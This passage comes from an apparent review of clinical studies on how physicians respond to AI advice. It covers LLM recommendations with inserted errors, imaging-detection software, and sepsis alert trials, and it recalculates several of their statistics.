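| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (about 8 to 20) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The adjusted differences are larger than the differences between the raw averages (11.6 and 14.4 points), so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the statistical model. The researchers wrote their analysis plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), about three weeks before the trial began.

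These averages understate the effect of each flawed recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the flawed advice affected only its own cases, the whole difference arose in three of the six cases, and the difference in those cases was twice the average, or 29 to 37 extra wrong first diagnoses per 100 flawed recommendations. On the same assumption, the physicians still reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with flawed advice.

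Some participants may have avoided the inserted errors only because they didn't read the advice. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors. If the other 30% never saw the advice, the flawed recommendations would have caused 40 to 50 wrong diagnoses per 100 among those who read them. This rough calculation suggests that reading the advice was considerably riskier than the headline figure of 14 points implies.

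### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source, so the result may not be specific to automation. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might have made the same mistake. The trial can't rule this out, because the flawed text always came from ChatGPT.

Separating the two would take a control group that received the same text, errors included, under a colleague's name. With sound and flawed versions under both names, the part of the harm that belongs to automation would be

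(score with sound AI advice − score with flawed AI advice) − (score with sound colleague's advice − score with flawed colleague's advice).

If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points whichever source it was attributed to, the difference between sources would be zero and "automation bias" would be the wrong term. The trial also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

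Whether doctors trust a language model more than they would trust a colleague affects which safeguards are worth trying, even though a patient given the wrong drug is harmed either way. Teaching doctors about the particular weaknesses of language models makes most sense if they do trust the model more. If any confident suggestion has the same effect, it would be more useful to have them form their own view before seeing any advice.

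### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Two Spanish experiments are relevant to the objection, although they used a supposed AI classification rather than a language model. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them to treat a fictitious disease with an unproven drug. After exclusions, the first experiment had 105 physicians and the second had 118.

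Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. On-screen labels, attributed to an AI, described 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, the chance of recovery was the same for both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

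| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

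In the first experiment, physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients with the "lowly sensitive" label. That meant about five fewer recoveries per 30 patients than in the other group.

The physicians' own decisions also made the false labels look true. Anyone keeping a rough tally in the first experiment would have seen about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 48% of the others. The whole gap arose because physicians gave the second group less of the drug. To discover that the labels were false, a physician had to compare only the patients who had received the drug.

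That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where about 70% of patients in both groups recovered whether or not they were treated, yet the ratings still differed by 20 points. Physicians may have remembered successes, meaning patients who took the drug and got better. They would have seen about 16 of these in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the other. They also left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few patients for comparison. Physicians who gave the drug more often rated it as more effective, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

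Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), a news report on the experiments, attributes the result to professional laziness and wrongly says the patients in the second experiment did not heal, when most of them did. Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate because earlier research had found that people readily credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

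The labels can explain only the difference between the two groups. The general belief in a useless drug can't be attributed to them, because no physicians did the task without labels and even the "lowly sensitive" patients got a rating of 47. Two other findings favour Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view. In 2025 the same team had found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification that they did not attribute to an AI. And in the first of the 2026 experiments, physicians who thought the AI more reliable were no more swayed by its labels when deciding whom to treat. Still, nobody has given one group of physicians an AI's labels and another group the same labels from a human expert.

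Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be too artificial to generalize from. Participants reported their own profession, and they knew nothing about a patient except the label. With no other information, it was reasonable to follow the AI at first, but a mistake to continue. ICU physicians have much more information. They can see within minutes whether noradrenaline has raised a patient's blood pressure, so they would soon notice a false label about that drug. But they never see whether a patient who died would have survived on a different treatment, so a false label about survival could go unnoticed for years.

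### Training, warning lights and thinking first

Qazi and colleagues' first trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, since everyone had it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study outside intensive care, cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are trained in AI. Both findings could be true, because getting good answers from a model and noticing bad ones are different skills.

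Vinas told Digital Health Insights that training in critical thinking has reduced people's tendency to see causes where there are none. Such training might help with her task, where comparing treated with untreated patients would have revealed the truth. It's less clear what habit would help physicians catch a well-written but mistaken diagnosis, and the physicians in Pakistan had already been taught to evaluate AI output critically.

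*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later preprint from the same team, tests a way to help physicians decide which advice to check. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. One group saw the recommendations alone, while the other also got a "nudge". Physicians in the nudge group were shown how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. They also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families.

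Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The gain could range from trivial to about as large as the loss in the first trial. Physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show which one worked. Clinical Trials Finder's copy of the registration lists a planned enrolment of 50 rather than 72, which would weaken the evidence if the researchers had extended recruitment after looking at the results.

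According to that registration, the main question was whether the nudge would reduce uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The 7.6 points don't measure this directly, because they combine the effect on flawed advice with the effect on sound advice. A warning light can help physicians catch flawed advice, but it can also make them doubt a correct diagnosis. The table shows two invented combinations of these effects that would both produce the published average, and the overall result of each if only one recommendation in ten were flawed.

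| | Effect on flawed cases | Effect on sound cases | Average with half flawed | Average with one in ten flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge affects only flawed cases | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Nudge also causes needless doubt | +21.2 | −6.0 | +7.6 | −3.3 |

In the second row, a safeguard that works well in the trial makes physicians less accurate in practice. A hospital would need separate estimates of the two effects before adopting the safeguard.

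The nudge may also work better on inserted errors than on real ones. Three other language models are likely to disagree with an answer that a researcher has changed from correct to wrong. But if ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a case is misleading or the medical literature is limited, the other models may well make the same mistake and turn the light green. Physicians who had learned to rely on the light would then have even less reason to check.

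Asking doctors to form their own view before they see the AI's advice does not require a second model. Xu, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, and that physicians did too, particularly when the model's explanation came first. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. These findings are compatible, because deferring to advice that is usually right reduces accuracy only slightly on average. Thinking first should help mainly when the advice is wrong.

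### Error rates that researchers chose

The most alarming figures on critical care are available only second-hand. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* by Hudes describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians worked on written neurocritical care cases (patients with life-threatening brain conditions). They made a harmful choice in 49.4% of targeted decisions when the AI advice was steered towards harm, and in 2.0% when it was not. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

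No hospital would keep using software that was seriously wrong half the time, but researchers choose such rates because a realistic one would produce too few errors to study. If one recommendation in 50 were wrong, 22 physicians with six cases each would see fewer than three errors in total, on average. A high error rate is therefore a sensible way to measure how physicians respond to an error, but it provides very little evidence of how often they will be misled at work.

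In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, a flawed recommendation lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by about 28 points (twice the adjusted difference). At a lower error rate of one in ten recommendations, physicians would score about three points lower than with perfect advice. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether they would still do better than with no advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a preprint, reports that 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with a language model. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time.

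That 35% is close to the 29 to 37 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 flawed recommendations in the trial in Pakistan. The two measures aren't identical, and the similarity may be partly luck, but it suggests that physicians in both studies were about equally easy to mislead, even though one study's results look alarming and the other's look encouraging. The studies differed in how often the advice was wrong. In the preprint, beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Given the net gain of 11.8 points, that means roughly 15 answers per 100 changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong.

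The same rates allow another break-even calculation. Let *A* be the share of cases in which only the model is right and *B* the share in which only the physician is right. Then

change in accuracy = 0.643 × *A* − 0.354 × *B*

which is positive whenever *A* is more than about 55% of *B*. On these figures, even a model slightly less accurate than the physicians would help them, provided that it got different cases right. Inserting errors into advice that physicians could have done without makes *B* large and *A* small, and the result is then almost bound to be a loss.

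This assumes that physicians would keep resisting wrong answers at the same rate, and they might not. In the preprint, their resistance depended heavily on whether the model's answer included a supporting citation. Without citations, physicians accepted 34% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones, a gap of 26 percentage points. With citations, they accepted 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points, so they trusted the model more but were worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Citations are supposed to help doctors check answers, but here they seem to have discouraged checking more than they helped it.

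A model's track record could have a similar effect. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of language-model advice on real requests from physicians to specialists, notes that high accuracy can make errors more likely to go unnoticed. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues established a record of accuracy by making the first ten suggestions correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy then fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a suggestion was wrong. Physicians who see three errors in six cases could easily become suspicious. After a hundred good answers in a row, they might be easier to mislead than anyone in these trials, although each would encounter far fewer errors.

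Real errors may also differ in kind from inserted ones. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test, made up 76.6% of the severely harmful mistakes in the NOHARM evaluation, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. A doctor can recognize a wrong diagnosis as implausible, but she will notice a missing test only if she would have thought of it herself. Experiments that insert false statements don't measure how often doctors miss omissions.

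The little evidence from real patients comes from outpatient care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart (p = 0.81), and the diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would probably miss a doctor who accepted one dangerous suggestion in every 50 consultations, because the overall pattern of her notes would barely change.

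## Chest imaging read with AI by novices and experts

AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, possibly because its output on images is easier to check. A clinician can look again at a suspicious spot the software marks on a scan, but checking a language model's diagnosis can take nearly as much thought as reaching one. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers this explanation, though no trial has tested it. The heatmap results in the respiratory failure experiment suggest that a second look helps more when the clinician can read the scan. Novices have the most to learn from the software, but they may also be the worst at noticing its mistakes.

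### Lung ultrasound in a Vietnamese intensive care unit

Lung ultrasound is cheap and can be done at the bedside, but the images are hard to read. Air-filled lung produces horizontal lines called A-lines. Fluid in the lung tissue produces vertical streaks called B-lines, which merge (become "confluent") as the fluid increases. Telling them apart matters when treating a patient in shock from dengue, who needs intravenous fluid but can be given too much.

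Nhat, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, first asked 276 doctors across Vietnam to classify ten ultrasound clips without AI. Beginners classified 68.7% correctly, and doctors who used lung ultrasound in daily practice did little better, at 73.4%. Experts scored 95.0%, but there were only four of them, giving 38 correct answers out of 40.

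The researchers then tested software that names the pattern on the screen. With recorded clips, it raised the accuracy of 57 non-experts from 68.9% to 82.9%. Fourteen of them later scanned seven patients with dengue shock, and were right 68.1% of the time without the software and 93.4% with it. The median time to read a clip fell from 12.1 to 5.0 seconds, and median confidence rose from 3 to 4 on a four-point scale. The researchers didn't test experts with the software, so we can't tell from this study whether it would help, slow or mislead them.

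The bedside gain is impressive but comes from only 312 clips of seven patients with the same disease. Much of it came from confluent B-lines, which clinicians identified 6% of the time without the software and 92% of the time with it. On recorded clips, accuracy for ordinary B-lines fell slightly with the software, from 63% to 59%. The software often displayed both "B-lines" and "confluent B-lines" for the same clip, and the clinician had to choose. The averages also combine clips the software read correctly with clips it misread, so some of the clinicians' greater speed and confidence could reflect over-reliance. The clinicians seem to have been aware of this risk, since ten of the 14 wanted an expert to recheck their AI-assisted readings.

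In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Pneumothorax Detection Via Novice-Acquired Ultrasound*, Cote, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave medical students and bedside nurses, all complete beginners, five minutes of ultrasound training. The trainees then scanned patients who had just had a chest tube removed, most of them in intensive care. An independent expert judged all of the scans good enough to read. Software later searched the clips for a sign of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. It caught 76% of the clips with the sign, compared with 94% in an earlier test on other images, and raised 113 false alarms for 76 correct ones. Cote and colleagues attributed part of the drop to image quality and part to the probe's settings. They tested the software rather than anyone's decisions, but a clinician who relied on it would make the same errors.

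### Pneumothorax in patients lying flat

A ventilator can force more air into a pneumothorax until it compresses the heart, so a missed one is especially dangerous in intensive care. It's also easier to miss there, because patients are X-rayed lying on their backs and the air collects where the image shows it poorly.

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) had six intensive care physicians in Tokyo read chest X-rays. The physicians recorded an answer for each image, then answered again after seeing a commercial program's heatmap. The correct answers came from CT scans taken within six hours. Sensitivity is the share of pneumothoraces found.

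| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three residents | 46.8% | 57.3% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Three specialists | 65.6% | 68.0% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Software alone | – | 61.0% | – | 94.3% |

The only statistically significant changes were the residents' gain in sensitivity and the specialists' gain in specificity. Each group improved on the measure where the software was better. The residents had been finding fewer pneumothoraces than the software, and the specialists had been raising more false alarms than it did.

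Nakamura and colleagues attribute the specialists' flat sensitivity to a ceiling effect. This explanation fits the large pneumothoraces, 94.4% of which the specialists found unaided, but they missed about a third of all pneumothoraces. The software found only 44.9% of the small ones, so it probably didn't help much where the specialists most needed it.

With the heatmaps, the residents found 88.9% of the large pneumothoraces, up from 71.4%, but they could have gained more, since the software alone found 97.4%. They may have dismissed some correct heatmaps, which mark an area without naming the abnormality. The comparison is rough because the readers saw different sets of X-rays, and six physicians from one hospital can't represent residents and specialists in general.

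### A second reader for emergency physicians

In a larger study, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) sent an online survey with 20 chest X-rays to emergency physicians in Türkiye, and 231 completed it. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, five obvious and five subtle. Physicians first said whether they saw one. They then saw the same image with the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

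The share of answers in favour of a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7% with the software, although the researchers had expected it to reduce CT use. The largest rise was among emergency specialists looking at subtle cases, from 12.5% to 55.1%.

Most of the 42.6-point rise in specialists' CT requests comes from how the survey was coded, and the rise is not a gain in accuracy. Before the software's marks appeared, physicians counted as wanting a CT only if they answered "not sure, I would order further imaging". A specialist who spotted the pneumothorax and would have ordered a CT anyway was therefore counted as not wanting one before the marks appeared and wanting one after. The published counts imply that 68 of the specialists' 146 CT requests came from physicians who had already recognized the pneumothorax, and these requests account for 25.7 of the 42.6 points.

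A fairer measure is the share of subtle cases in which the physician either recognized the pneumothorax at the start or wanted a CT that would reveal it. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Physicians | Wanted a CT, before and after AI | Recognized the pneumothorax or wanted a CT, before and after AI |
|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 17.1% to 53.3% (+36.1) | 67.1% to 79.7% (+12.6) |
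| Emergency residents | 16.3% to 43.1% (+26.8) | 73.9% to 89.5% (+15.6) |
| Emergency specialists | 12.5% to 55.1% (+42.6) | 75.1% to 92.1% (+17.0) |

On this measure, the specialists gained at least as much as the less qualified physicians. When physicians were grouped by years in practice, CT requests rose most among recent graduates (25.3 points, against 13 to 14 for the other groups), but that figure has the same coding problem.

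CT requests also rose for patients without a pneumothorax, from 7.1% to 12.8%, although the software had marked nothing on their X-rays. This rise may also be an artefact, because the two answers contradicted each other in 30.2% of all responses. When those responses are excluded, the rise for patients without a pneumothorax disappears, and the overall rise shrinks to 5.1 percentage points. Nobody ordered a real scan, so the effect on actual CT use is unknown. Four in five of the physicians nevertheless thought such software could reduce unnecessary CTs.

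The researchers included only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so following it was always right and the study could not measure over-reliance. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the same program with a single emergency physician. The program added most on pneumothorax, nodules and rib fractures, while the physician more often found fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue that the program had missed. A physician who took an unmarked X-ray to be normal could therefore miss findings she would have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten UK breast-screening readers in which this seems to have happened. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

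### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared how physicians responded to mistakes attributed to an AI and to the same mistakes attributed to a colleague, which Qazi and colleagues' trial did not do. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but some participants read that they came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that they came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist.

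Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from AI (p = 0.001), while the other physicians' ratings didn't differ significantly. But the label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses, and wrong advice was not detectably more harmful with one label than with the other. Radiologists apparently followed the AI-labeled advice even though they thought less of it. For this task, at least, "automation bias" looks like a general readiness to accept advice.

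The published figures imply that radiologists were right about 90% of the time with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 75% and 38%. Radiologists were therefore more accurate with either kind of advice, but the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong advice was nearly the same in both groups (40 and 38 points). The scoring was generous, because a physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as right even if her own diagnosis was also wrong. The experiment did not measure how accurate physicians were without advice.

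Gaube and colleagues' experiment also provides only weak evidence that some radiologists are gullible and others critical. Each radiologist saw just two wrong suggestions, and 28% were misled by both and 28% by neither. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled each time, 25% would be misled by both and 25% by neither.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is the usual evidence that it does, although it did not involve intensive care and the AI was simulated. The first two columns below give the accuracies reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the others give the overall accuracy calculated at the AI error rate used in the experiment (30%) and at a lower one.

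| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. The experiment didn't test the radiologists without AI, so the very experienced ones may simply have been better at reading the difficult mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a small study of brain scans, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI falsely flagged one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable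 in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 of these readings, but the pattern agrees with the mammography result.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. The researchers analysed how 140 radiologists judged the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without a real AI model. Error was the distance between the radiologist's estimate and the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. AI reduced this error by up to 1.4 points for some radiologists and increased it by up to 1.3 for others. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. When the researchers combined the three, the radiologists expected to benefit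 more improved by 0.07 points and the rest by 0.09.

Poor unaided performance didn't reliably predict a benefit from AI either. The weakest readers seemed to gain most when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the association was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Reusing cases can make weak readers appear to benefit from AI because a radiologist who misreads an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI.

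The mammography and chest X-ray results are compatible because they measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured how badly wrong advice misleads radiologists, while Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Suppose that right advice raises a novice's accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, and that the figures for an expert are 4 and 16. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the average effects are

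novice: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0

expert: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

The novice would prove two and a half times as easy to mislead as the expert in an experiment with wrong advice, but a study of average benefit would show no difference between them. In the table above, the most and least experienced groups are almost 10 points apart when 30% of suggestions are wrong, but only about 4 points apart when 5% are wrong, assuming that radiologists resist rare errors as well as common ones.

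The two studies do agree about the effect of the software's mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that less accurate AI predictions helped radiologists less, and that inaccurate ones made them perform worse.

They also compared radiologists with each other, split at six years of experience. Differences could still appear between people with very different training, such as the residents and specialists in Tokyo, though junior and senior physicians on the simulated ward stopped unsafe doses about equally often. A hospital therefore can't use a clinician's years of service to predict whether the software will help her. It would have to test her with and without the software, and include far more than two wrong suggestions.

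## Alerts for sepsis and deterioration in patient trials

In most of the experiments so far, clinicians were already thinking about a patient when the AI's advice appeared. Alert software instead monitors every patient and interrupts staff when one seems to be getting worse. A hospital can switch alerts on for some patients or wards and leave them off for others, so researchers have tested them in randomized trials on real patients. Those trials have mostly counted deaths, days in hospital and hours to treatment, and have rarely counted errors.

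### From a risk score to a treatment

Suppose a patient in an ICU is developing sepsis and nobody has noticed. Software reads her latest measurements from the electronic record, perhaps once an hour, and calculates a risk score for sepsis. (Other scores estimate the risk of low blood pressure, or of deterioration from any cause.) When the score crosses a threshold, the software alerts staff, for example by phoning the nurse in charge. The nurse examines the patient and, if an infection seems possible, a physician also assesses her and orders blood cultures, antibiotics and perhaps fluids. She gets antibiotics hours earlier than she otherwise would have.

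The alert prevents an omission error only if all of this happens and the staff had not already spotted the problem. A correct alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics prevents no error, although it counts as a success when researchers measure the software's accuracy. Alerts can also cause errors. A false one may lead a physician to give antibiotics to a patient without an infection, which is a commission error. A nurse who expects a call whenever something is wrong may look less closely at a patient when no call comes.

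### Why most alerts are false

Take software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Both figures look good. Now suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients on a hospital's general wards are developing sepsis. The software flags 18 of them, but it also flags 98 of the other 980:

share of alerts that are true = 18 / (18 + 98) = 15.5%

The software flags nine-tenths of the patients developing sepsis and a tenth of the others, but the others are so much more numerous that more than five alerts in six are false. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were developing sepsis, 69% of the alerts would be true. The same software could therefore be useful in an ICU, where sepsis is common, but a nuisance on a ward.

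In this example, the software checks each patient once, but in practice it may recalculate the score all day. If every hourly check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, 21% of patients without sepsis would trigger at least one alarm in 24 hours. With a check every 15 minutes, 62% would. The real figures would be lower because a patient's successive readings resemble each other, but a low false-alarm rate per check can still produce frequent false alarms across a ward.

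Frequent false alarms erode trust and make clinicians less responsive, according to Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. A nurse who has answered a dozen false alarms may reasonably delay answering the next one. If staff in the example acted on only half of the alerts, without knowing which ones mattered, they would reach nine of the 20 patients. They would reach the same number by acting on every alert from software with a sensitivity of 45%.

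A less sensitive setting might then catch more patients. If a higher threshold lowers the sensitivity to 70% and raises the specificity to 97%, the software produces about 43 alerts instead of 116, and 14 of them are true. If the staff act on nine in ten alerts, they reach about 13 of the 20 patients. These response rates are invented, but they show why a hospital can't choose a threshold from the software's accuracy alone. Pinsky and colleagues say that the best balance between missed cases, false alarms and early warning varies by use. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grading alerts by urgency and suppressing them when the team is already resuscitating the patient.

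### Ten randomized trials

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomized trials of software meant to influence decisions as clinicians made them. The trials included about 100,000 adult ICU patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerized decision support. Eight of the ten improved at least one process outcome, such as how early staff recognized deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Two reported lower mortality, and most of the others found no consistent effect on patient outcomes.

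Improving "at least one" process outcome is not a demanding test. A trial that measured ten independent outcomes would have about a 22% chance of finding a significant improvement in at least one of them, even if the software had no effect. Luck is still unlikely to explain improvements in eight trials out of ten, so software probably does change what ICU staff do. But the count doesn't measure how large or worthwhile those changes were. Munoz and colleagues also found that many trials didn't fully report how clinicians interacted with the AI, which makes over-reliance and under-reliance hard to study.

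*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult ICUs published between July 2020 and June 2024. It graded each study on a nine-level scale of readiness, from identifying a problem to routine clinical use. About 74% got no further than building a model or early testing, and 24% validated a model on outside data. Only 25 studies (2%) reached real-time testing on a working unit or a later stage, and none reached routine use. None of the 25 tested a language model. The review excluded software intended for use beyond the ICU, so its figures don't cover the early-warning products that hospitals run on all their wards.

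Munoz and colleagues describe the software in the two trials with lower mortality as a sepsis prediction model in one and a machine-learning early-warning system in the other. Those descriptions fit a 2017 trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the 2025 CONCERN trial, which differ greatly in size and setting.

### A small sepsis trial with a large effect

The UCSF trial ran from December 2016 to February 2017 in two mixed medical and surgical intensive care units with 32 monitored beds. A computer randomly assigned 142 adults to two groups. For 75 of them, the hospital used only its existing sepsis detector, which applied fixed cut-offs to vital signs and laboratory results. For the other 67, it also ran an algorithm, made by the company Dascena, that used mostly vital signs to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every hour. If the score rose above 80, the nurse in charge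 got a phone call. The call included no advice on treatment, and the nurse followed the hospital's usual procedure for suspected sepsis.

| | Existing detector only | With the algorithm | Published p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hospital stay | 13.0 days | 10.3 days | 0.042 |
| Average ICU stay | 8.4 days | 6.3 days | 0.030 |
| Died in hospital | 16 of 75 (21.3%) | 6 of 67 (9.0%) | 0.018 |
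| Received antibiotics | 39 of 75 (52%) | 31 of 67 (46%) | – |
| Had blood cultures | 30 of 75 (40%) | 22 of 67 (33%) | – |

Patients in the algorithm group who received antibiotics got them 2.76 hours earlier on average, and blood cultures were taken 2.79 hours earlier. The alerts may have sped up treatment, but the share of patients who received antibiotics did not rise, so there is no sign that the calls led physicians to treat more people unnecessarily.

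A fall in mortality of more than half would be extraordinary for a phone call without treatment advice, and the statistics are weaker than they look. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect a benefit but not a harm. Conventional two-tailed tests would double the p values. The p value for length of stay, the primary outcome, would then be 0.084, which is not significant. The p value for mortality would be about 0.036, but one more death in the algorithm group would have raised it to about 0.07.

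The pattern of deaths is also unexpected for a sepsis alert, because about half of the apparent benefit came from patients who weren't diagnosed with sepsis. The published percentages imply that 8 of the 20 patients with a sepsis diagnosis died in the control group, compared with 3 of 22 in the algorithm group. Among patients without the diagnosis, that leaves 8 deaths out of 55 in the control group and 3 out of 45 in the algorithm group. The researchers suggest that early treatment may have stopped some patients from developing severe sepsis, which could explain part of this. The algorithm group may also have happened to contain patients who were more likely to survive.

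The same staff cared for both groups, and they could tell from a phone call that a patient was in the algorithm group. The researchers acknowledge that nurses may have watched these patients more closely for the rest of their stay. In a unit with a fixed number of nurses, this may have left less attention for the control group. The researchers also argued that a case missed by the algorithm carried no additional risk because the old detector was still running, but this assumes that staff stayed as watchful as before. Two of the researchers worked for Dascena.

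### A warning system based on nurses' checks

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) looks in patient records for signs that nurses are worried. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on her more often, so the signs include how often and when nurses make their assessments. The software turns these signs into an hourly risk score for the care team, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. A physician who sees the score rise learns that the nurses are worried, even if nobody has phoned. The score covers deterioration from any cause, so the physician still has to find out what is wrong.

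The year-long trial covered 74 clinical units in two health systems and 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them with the warning system. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. These are relative changes, so if, for example, 2% of patients would have died without the system, a 35.6% reduction would mean about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 stays.

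Some of this evidence comes from outside intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists unexpected transfer to an ICU as a planned outcome, which can happen only to patients outside the ICU. If Munoz and colleagues counted all of CONCERN's hospital stays, it supplies well over half of their 100,000 "ICU patients". The result is therefore better evidence about hospital patients in general than about ICU patients, who already have a nurse close by and continuous monitoring.

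The researchers randomized whole units instead of individual patients. This avoids UCSF's problem of the same nurses caring for both groups at once, but it makes the trial less precise than its size suggests, because patients on one unit share the same staff and habits. With about 823 stays per unit, the usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (823 − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* measures how much more alike the outcomes are within a unit than between units. If *ρ* were 0.01 (an assumed value), the design effect would be about 9.2, and the 60,893 stays would carry as much information as 6,600 independent ones. That would still be nearly 50 times as many as at UCSF.

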